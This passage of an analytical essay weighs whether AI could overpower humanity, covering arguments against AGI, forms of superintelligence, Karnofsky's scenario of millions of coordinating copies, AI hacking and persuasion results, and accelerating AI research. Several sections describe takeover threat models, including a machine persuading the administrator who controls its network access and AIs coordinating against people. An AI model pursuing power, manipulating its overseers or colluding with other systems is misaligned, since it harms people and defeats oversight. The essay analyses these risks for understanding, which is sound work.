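so the crowd's average wealth rises by 5 per cent a round. A single player over many rounds gets the geometric mean,

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

and loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has 52p.

They think that learning from data fails in complex systems for a related reason. A machine-learning system's error on past cases reliably predicts its error on future cases only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Human affairs keep changing, so good results on a billion old conversations don't guarantee a good result on the next one. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland recounts one of the book's examples in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024). The right length for a pause in a conversation depends on whether the occasion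 is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and even on whether they have just looked at their phone.

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes the book's definitions of "synoptic" and "adequate" models. A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or emulate its behaviour. An adequate model meets the requirements of a particular job, and it may be approximate as long as its errors don't matter for that job. A weather model can be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow but useless for planning a wedding next month. Whether an adequate model exists therefore depends on the job, which makes it hard to prove that none exists for human-level intelligence in general.

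### Impossible or only very difficult

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, notes that the claim that nobody can model a complex system can mean either that no known method works or that no method ever could. The book's argument requires the second meaning. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. The book has no comparable proof. It surveys existing methods, finds each insufficient, and cites famous physicists who doubted that mathematics would ever overcome the problem. This is evidence that modeling a complex system is very difficult, but not that it is impossible.

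Non-ergodicity alone does not make a process hard to learn. Suppose a bag contains a double-headed coin and a double-tailed coin, and someone draws one and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because every history is all heads or all tails while the average over many histories is half heads and half tails. Yet anyone can predict all future tosses after seeing one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their gamble is much simpler than real complex systems. Those systems must then be hard to learn because of the way they keep changing. When circumstances change, a learner is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it still might.

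Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper also answers an argument from physics. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical but reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles and for the surroundings that constantly affect it. They do not claim that a computer could not run the model if somebody had it, so the barrier they describe is a practical one. Their reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, but most AI developers are not trying to copy brains.

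Other critics claim that human thought is strictly non-computable. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that the sentence is true, so no such system can capture the human mind. Simon points out that the argument works only if people can do this for every such system, which is doubtful. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and people often cannot tell whether a complicated system is consistent.

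*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also cites a result by the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards that no digital computer can exactly compute the solutions to certain differential equations. This would matter if intelligence depended on exact solutions to those equations, which nobody has shown. Engineers often manage without exact solutions. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, but NASA used approximations to hit an asteroid 7 million miles away and change its course.

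### Matching an ability without copying the brain

The claim that engineers must emulate the human system is the weakest step in the argument. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which requires only the same results. A pocket calculator gets the same answer as a schoolchild without adding in the same way. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

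Simon makes a related distinction between copying one particular thing and producing another of the same kind. No model can predict days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a model can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, an AGI has to be intelligent but doesn't have to replicate any particular person. Simon compares such an AGI to a 1980s drum machine, which people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

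Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy. They think no program can come close enough, because a program can only produce output that resembles that of a complex system. But when the question is what a machine can do, the resemblance only has to be close enough for the task.

AI developers also don't need a theory of how people perform a task, since they can train a neural network on examples. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this result doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. Their objection defeats one argument that AGI is possible, but it doesn't prove that AGI is impossible.

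Their most appealing evidence is that people cope with complex systems every day. They argue that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which they regard as the essence of intelligence. Simon doubts that people cope that well. People can't predict next month's weather, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If rough rules of thumb are good enough for people, a machine may not need a full model of the world either; otherwise, people don't meet the standard themselves.

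Driving is a practical test of the argument, because a city street has weather, crowds and drivers who react to one another. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that self-driving cars need a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, and that such proof is unattainable for complex systems. He replies that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people. By 2025 Waymo's taxis had far fewer than human drivers in the areas where they operated. The book may be right that nobody can prove a car safe on an open street, but there is no such proof for human drivers either.

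Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against brain emulation. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them. Yet they could not model its behaviour, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). This failure is a serious concern for anyone who expects to reach AGI by scanning a human brain, but it is much less relevant to language models, which are not built that way.

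### The predictions and the machines of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith have also made more specific claims, which are easier to test than the general argument. In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI requires conversation, which no machine could master. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), a University at Buffalo press release about the book, contains other such claims.

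| Year | What Landgrebe and Smith said machines could not do | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Converse on an open-ended range of topics without the person having to make allowances | Largely wrong for short conversations; more plausible for work that lasts weeks |
| 2019 | Fully work out what speakers leave implicit | GPT-5 got full marks on written questions about other people's beliefs, but models still missed cues that nobody pointed out |
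| 2022 | Discover the rules of activities in an open environment | Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions, but their rules were fixed |
| 2022 | Rival the cognitive performance of a crow | No direct comparison; robots were still clumsy with many objects |
| 2026 | Cope with sequences of text absent from their training data | Wrong, given the new proofs in mathematics |
| 2026 | Acquire practical know-how, because suitable training data can never exist | Too strong, since robots learn from recorded movements, but their skills were patchy |

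The 2019 paper gave three reasons why machines could not master conversation. No known type of mathematical model fitted it, nobody could collect enough examples, and the words alone did not contain everything a listener needed to know. The second reason now looks like a mistake about learning, because a child learns to talk after hearing only a tiny fraction of possible conversations.

The paper also held that training requires examples labeled with the right outputs. Ordinary text provides these outputs for a language model, since each next word is the right output. Landgrebe and Smith had considered methods that learn from unlabeled sequences and thought these methods changed nothing.

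How much these models understand is still disputed. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought in 2023 that they had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, but was unsure whether they would learn pragmatics, the use of language in context. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed Turing's test and whether passing it would show intelligence.

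The 2026 paper is dated 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results, but its evidence comes from older tests. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped reporting in February. OpenAI had checked 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which counted against the models. Models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such scores are poor evidence of general intelligence, though they accept that bad tests don't prove their own thesis.

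Contamination cannot explain the new proofs, but Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they have always accepted that machines can outperform people in such confined settings. This reply would preserve their main argument, but they would have to give up the claim about unfamiliar text. Open-ended work would then be the real test, and the results as of late 2026 are mixed. Agents lost track of office tasks, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but they improved from one model to the next, which would be surprising if a mathematical barrier were holding them back.

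### From intelligence to rule

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will ever equal human cognition as a whole, machines could still rule people if ruling doesn't require such cognition, and the book's own categories suggest that it doesn't. Computers are logic systems, so the argument gives no reason to expect people to remain better than machines at breaking into them. A machine that could never judge the right pause at a memorial dinner might still be able to take over a bank's payment system. Such a machine could meet Carlsmith's threshold for dangerous AI, which is well short of AGI.

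Simon also argues that even if complexity limits how well any computer can cope with the world, a machine might still do better than people at the tasks that bring power, as people do better than chimpanzees. People do this without a complete model of a chimpanzee's brain or of a forest. Complexity would limit the machine's ability to plan far ahead, but it limits the machine's human opponents too.

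Landgrebe and Smith's separate reason for confidence is that machines can have no will of their own. According to the University at Buffalo, they hold that every AI application rests on human intentions. This is a claim about propensity, and it would not rule out harm from a machine pursuing a goal its owner had given it.

Fjelland agrees that AGI is impossible but rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule, though he does not mean "rule" literally. He worries that people lose skills they no longer practise and stop noticing when the technology is wrong. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* sailed from Bermuda towards Boston with a displaced GPS antenna. The crew trusted the navigation system for about thirty hours, even when an officer failed to see a buoy the ship should have passed, and the ship ran aground on a sandbank. The accident shows how people can give up control to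 a very simple machine, although it was not domination, because a satellite receiver has no general intelligence and opposes nobody. A society that had forgotten how to manage without its machines would find it harder to overrule them.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the book's argument might support the opposite of its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. People often build things they don't fully understand, and the developers of a neural network cannot predict everything it will do. If intelligent systems are too complex to model, people may be able to build one without being able to prove that it is safe.

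## Abilities above the human level that could give a machine power

A machine might fall short of human cognition overall but still exceed people in abilities that bring power. It could exceed them in several ways. One translation program might be no better than a professional translator but work a thousand times faster, while another might spot a double meaning that every translator has missed. It also matters which people the machine exceeds, since a burglar who can outrun one guard may still be caught by the police.

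### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as a person can follow a proof that a dog could not follow in a lifetime.

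Extra speed and extra workers are not interchangeable. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, as the notes point out, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the gain from sharing work out:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the job that the workers can divide among themselves, and N is the number of workers. If they can divide 90 per cent of a job, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, and a million finish it just under ten times as fast. A single fast mind doesn't have this limit, although it may still have to wait for outside events, such as the growth of a cell culture or the arrival of a delivery.

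Machines have an advantage in speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, as Carlsmith notes. The ratio is roughly ten million to one. But a language model needs billions of calculations to produce a single word, so the ratio doesn't mean that a machine thinks ten million times as fast as a person. Another advantage of software is that developers can copy it with its skills intact and edit a copy without harming the original. Some kinds of AI could also share memories directly.

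Bostrom expects each of the three forms of superintelligence to be able to lead to the others, since a fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, could design a better one. A machine might therefore need only one form at the start, but it would have to be good at AI research in particular.

### Which people the machine exceeds

Many machines outperform an ordinary adult at some task, and AlphaGo outperformed the best human players at Go. An organisation is harder to outperform because it combines many people's skills and can replace anyone who makes mistakes. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

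Organisations can also be slow. When someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, the company responds no faster than the one employee who tries to stop the thief, according to the reading-group notes. If the company is cleverer than the employee, it is because it spent months working out where to put staff and what to tell them. A machine could react faster than a company in an emergency and still be much worse at preparing for one.

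Human abilities limit what human organisations can do, and human values guide them to some extent. Carlsmith points out that a corporation consisting entirely of AI systems would have neither restraint.

The most demanding standard for a machine is to outperform all of humanity together. It would have to meet that standard if everyone united against it, but usually it would face only the people in its way.

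### Three lists of abilities

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower would outdo every criminal gang, intelligence agency and security company put together, including any AI they use.

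Carlsmith sets a lower bar for "advanced capability". A system only has to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. It should automate those tasks more or less completely, though it may consist of many smaller systems. A dangerous system also needs agentic planning and strategic awareness, so that it can recognize how more power would serve its goals and act accordingly.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A program that classifies proteins may need neither planning nor strategic awareness, and a self-driving car plans its route but, in Carlsmith's view, understands nothing about power. A system can count as planning even if it plans only after someone gives it a task and has no goals between tasks. A system that only answers questions could also count if it chose its answers to bring about some outcome.

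Hendrycks and colleagues define seven kinds of strategically important AI, most of them by what the AI can do. Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out complex campaigns against targets such as electricity grids and financial systems. Recursive AI can independently do all the research needed to create markedly better AI. Replacement AI does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The remaining kinds are AGI, superintelligence and self-sustaining AI.

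The lists overlap a good deal. Parentheses mark an ability that has no heading of its own.

| Source of power | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI | Intelligence amplification | (under scientific research) | Recursive AI |
| Long-range plans | Strategizing | Business, military and political strategy | None |
| Influence over people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | None |
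| Access to computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyberwarfare AI |
| New technology, including weapons | Technology research | Scientific research and engineering | Pandemic AI |
| Money and production | Economic productivity | (under business strategy) | Replacement AI |
| Survival without people | None | None | Self-sustaining AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that some of their seven kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Cyberwarfare AI, for example, would need to be excellent at programming but could be very poor at hearing, drawing or judging whether a joke has hurt someone's feelings. It might score low on their ten-domain scale and still be able to cut off a city's electricity.

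Some dangerous abilities don't give power to the machine that has them. If a terrorist used an AI to start a pandemic that killed millions of people, the AI might have no more control over anything than it had before. Hacking and persuasion can give a machine power because they bring resources it could reuse, such as money, computers and people willing to help.

### Why a threshold is hard to find

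Carlsmith has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for machines to overpower people, and doubts that one exists. No system below such a threshold could overpower people, and every system above it could.

AGI would not be necessary for a machine to dominate people if a narrower system could gain enough power through hacking and persuasion. AGI is also not sufficient, because a single machine that matched a well-educated adult would have only about as much power as one such adult.

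The precise threshold Carlsmith prefers is a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Reaching it seems much closer to sufficient for machines to be a threat, since people would by then depend on them for nearly everything, but Carlsmith doesn't think it is necessary. The looser standard of advanced capability deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might not threaten humanity even in large numbers. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts of when people will be in danger.

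A fixed threshold is also hard to set because, as Carlsmith notes, the tasks that bring power can change dramatically as technology and society change. Skill at hacking, for example, gives a machine less power once defenders use the same AI to repair their software, and more once a country connects its waterworks to the internet.

How much ability a machine would need to take power depends heavily on the opposition it faces. One of Bostrom's thresholds is for a "wise singleton", a patient, internally united agent that takes care to survive and has no opponents. *Superintelligence 8* reports that such an agent would need surprisingly little ability to take over much of the accessible universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. With several billion opponents, an agent of the same intelligence might fail to take over even a small organization.

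### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Machines might not need to be cleverer than people if they could outnumber them. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AI systems with ordinary human skills coordinated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. By "defeat" he means that the machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

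The numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumes that an AI able to do anything a remote worker can do arrives around 2036. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. After training, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. The amount of computation that went into training is enough for

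10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, which is about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them.

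The result is no more reliable than the two guesses behind it. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same amount of training, there would be 30 million copies, still a very large workforce. Using all of Cotra's central estimates would give more copies than Karnofsky's figure, but at a later date. The argument also assumes that the developer can still afford the computers after training. That seems reasonable, because investors who had paid to train a speculative system would presumably pay as much again to run one that could do any office job.

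Prices from 2026 suggest a much smaller number, at least for the most difficult work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two research projects in which Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, did most of the work. One took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices, or nearly $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a team of agents working around the clock would cost about $15 million a year, and a billion dollars would pay for fewer than 70 such teams. The comparison with Karnofsky's estimate is loose, because this is a retail price for exceptionally hard research, while his estimate covers only the computing needs of ordinary office work, and each team contained several agents. Still, the price suggests that a company with an expert-level AI may not be able to afford hundreds of millions of experts straight away.

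A few teams can still produce more than people can keep up with. In the other project, Claude wrote about a billion tokens, the short chunks of text that language models work with, in roughly a week. That is about as much as 500 people could say if they talked nonstop for that week. Anthropic's researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed several hundred hours to learn enough to check the result and write it up.

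Copies of one model may also share its mistakes, which makes them less useful than the same number of different people. At the start of that project, Claude insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks and gave up. It tried properly only after a researcher pointed out that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. A million copies with the same false belief would also have given up. Still, copies don't always agree. In the 60-hour project, one agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and both accepted it after exchanging messages.

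The history of science gives another reason to doubt that output grows in proportion to the number of workers. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. If so, the extra scientists achieved almost nothing. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says that many laboratories could do the first experiments on it, but within years a publishable experiment was extremely difficult. On this view, science needs more people because the remaining problems are harder.

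Either explanation implies that 300 million AI researchers would not make discoveries 300 million times as fast as one. This is only a limited problem for Karnofsky's argument, because much of his copies' work, such as writing software, trading shares and looking for security flaws, is easy to divide and doesn't require everyone to wait for the same experiment.

Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to be on the same side. Different companies and governments would own different AI systems, which might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the systems had different goals from people and coordinated against them. That is true, but coordination is one of his starting assumptions. He makes a good case that human-level AI could be strong enough to defeat humanity, but he gives little reason to expect that the systems would coordinate.

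### Hacking

Hacking appears on all three lists because so much money, information and equipment can be reached through computer networks. The 60-hour project concerned HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

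Claude found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had thought breaking the smallest type of key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and no system in use depended on HAWK. According to Anthropic, the researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

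The other project concerned AES, a cipher that protects a large share of the world's internet traffic. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still completely impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected.

The HAWK result is good evidence of expert-level ability, because specialists had looked for such weaknesses and anyone can check that the attack works. However, like the mathematical proofs, it comes from work in which a system can test its own attempts. Real break-ins also tend to exploit mistakes in software or careless users rather than the mathematics of encryption.

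Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on these more ordinary skills. It separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

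*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports significantly better results on simulated attacks with many steps. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed every time. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

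It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access, including up to $100 million worth of free use, so that they could secure their software. Serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

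Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both advantages save human experts a lot of time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw.

AI hacking in 2026 was at or near the level of the best humans by Carlsmith's standard. AI agents have also broken into real companies' systems during tests, so the skill extends beyond benchmarks. It was not yet a superpower by Bostrom's standard, because the organisations that defend software had the same models and received Mythos Preview first. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

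### Persuasion

A sufficiently persuasive machine could get people to transfer money, reveal passwords or leave it switched on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with very good human persuaders. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something non-political.

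| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, first two studies | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two long coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

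The AI won mainly because it was fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, though it still matched some of the best debaters in the world. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks much more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality.

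Speed helped because it let the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims was closely correlated with how persuasive each type of persuader was. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. A machine that lied would therefore lose little persuasiveness, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

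The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while talking with a fundraiser from a company that had collected for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

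The participants in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built the chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

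Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site for all users, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never saw a mention. Lack of exposure cannot fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a conversation about the subject. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never saw a mention, its effect on the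 other 60 per cent was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

These results make it less likely that a machine could gain power by quietly changing the opinions of a whole country. They are less relevant to a machine that needs to persuade one particular person, such as the administrator who controls its network access. The administrator has to talk to it every day, and the machine could raise the subject itself. But getting someone to break a rule that could get them fired is much harder than changing their view of an economic policy, and neither study tested anything like it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could try to influence the people who check them.

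Persuasive AI may also give power to the people who control it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if every side in a dispute uses the same few models, the companies that control those models could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Research on AI

AI research is special among these abilities because it could produce the others. In an example from *Superintelligence 8*, an AI that was excellent at AI research but hopeless with people could build itself better social skills. The effect of this ability is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can run the same laboratory twice, once with AI and once without.

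In experiments in early 2025, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. More recent models seem to speed developers up materially, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But programming is only part of AI research, and OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

Another approach is to look at whether AI itself is improving faster. Language models learn to predict text in a long first stage of training called pretraining. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts with a number called the loss:

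L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to about 0.69.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well its models over the years had predicted the company's own unseen code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

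This is surprising because progress normally gets harder. Under a typical scaling law, the loss depends on the amount of computing power C as follows:

L(C) = E + A / C^a

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and A and a are constants. Suppose a is 0.05. Using ten times as much computing power then removes about 11 per cent of the avoidable loss, and another tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what is left. Each improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the last and is slightly smaller. If a developer increased its computing power at a steady rate, the loss would therefore fall more and more slowly.

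The acceleration suggests that something else changed, such as the training methods, the data or the rate at which OpenAI added computing power. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics, so the company seems to expect AI's largest contribution to come later. Even if AI tools account for much of the recent progress, they would not be recursive AI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because recursive AI would have to carry out the whole process without people.

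## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Hacking, persuasion and AI research are separate abilities, and a machine could have one without the others. Some writers make a broader argument, that intelligence in general brings power. It starts from the position of people among the animals:

1. People control the fate of other species because people are more intelligent.
2. The same kind of advantage would work in a contest with people.
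3. A machine much more intelligent than people would therefore prevail over them.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" loosely, for a cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and explaining. One mind can still be more intelligent than another overall, just as a mansion is a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. This comparison works for a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. It is less helpful for a machine that is strong in some abilities but lacks an essential one.

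### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes this as a warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

Carlsmith calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Human control over other species has limits too. People can decide what happens to gorillas, but they have not rid cities of rats despite centuries of effort.

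The analogy could still hold if intelligence brings control only above some threshold, such as the ability to build on the inventions of earlier generations. Chimpanzees and mice are both below it. Machines that can read, write and program are arguably above it already, so the example of the mice offers people little comfort. But people are above the threshold too, so a contest between people and machines would differ from past encounters between people and species below it.

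Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces intelligent machines. This control is a reason to hope that machines would not compete with people, but it doesn't show that people would win if they did.

### Brains or shared culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a serious case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people rule other species because of what they learn from one another, rather than because of their intelligence. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of malnutrition beside an Australian creek where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. Both groups ate a fern called nardoo, but the explorers, though no less intelligent, didn't know how to prepare it properly. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, accepts that a single person without education or help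 would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), apply the same idea to science, arguing that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was cleverer. By their rough figures, the scientific revolution made the economy 10,000 times larger, although people's brains had not improved since hunter-gatherer times. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, comes from technology. By that measure, modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

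Culture alone can't explain human power, because learning so much from others takes an unusual mind. A chimpanzee raised in a library would not learn to read the books. It seems more likely that human intelligence made culture possible, and that culture then gave people most of their power.

This weakens the argument that a lone machine could be too clever to resist, but it does much less to weaken the argument about many machines that share what they know. Carlsmith points out that artificial agents can also form groups and use or create technology. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that Burke and Wills lacked. They can also pass ideas to one another, as the agents did when they attacked HAWK.

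The culture objection leaves an important difference between gorillas competing with people and people competing with machines. Gorillas can't read human books or use human weapons, but people can use what machines discover. Barak and Edelman support this with an idea from computing. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, so no other computer is more powerful in principle. They suggest that humanity passed a similar threshold with the help of language, printing and the internet. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

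If that is right, the gap between machines and people would not be like the gap between people and gorillas, because people could eventually understand any idea. But understanding something eventually may not be enough in a contest. A person working through a program by hand at one step a second would need about 63 years to do what a processor running at two billion steps a second does in one second.

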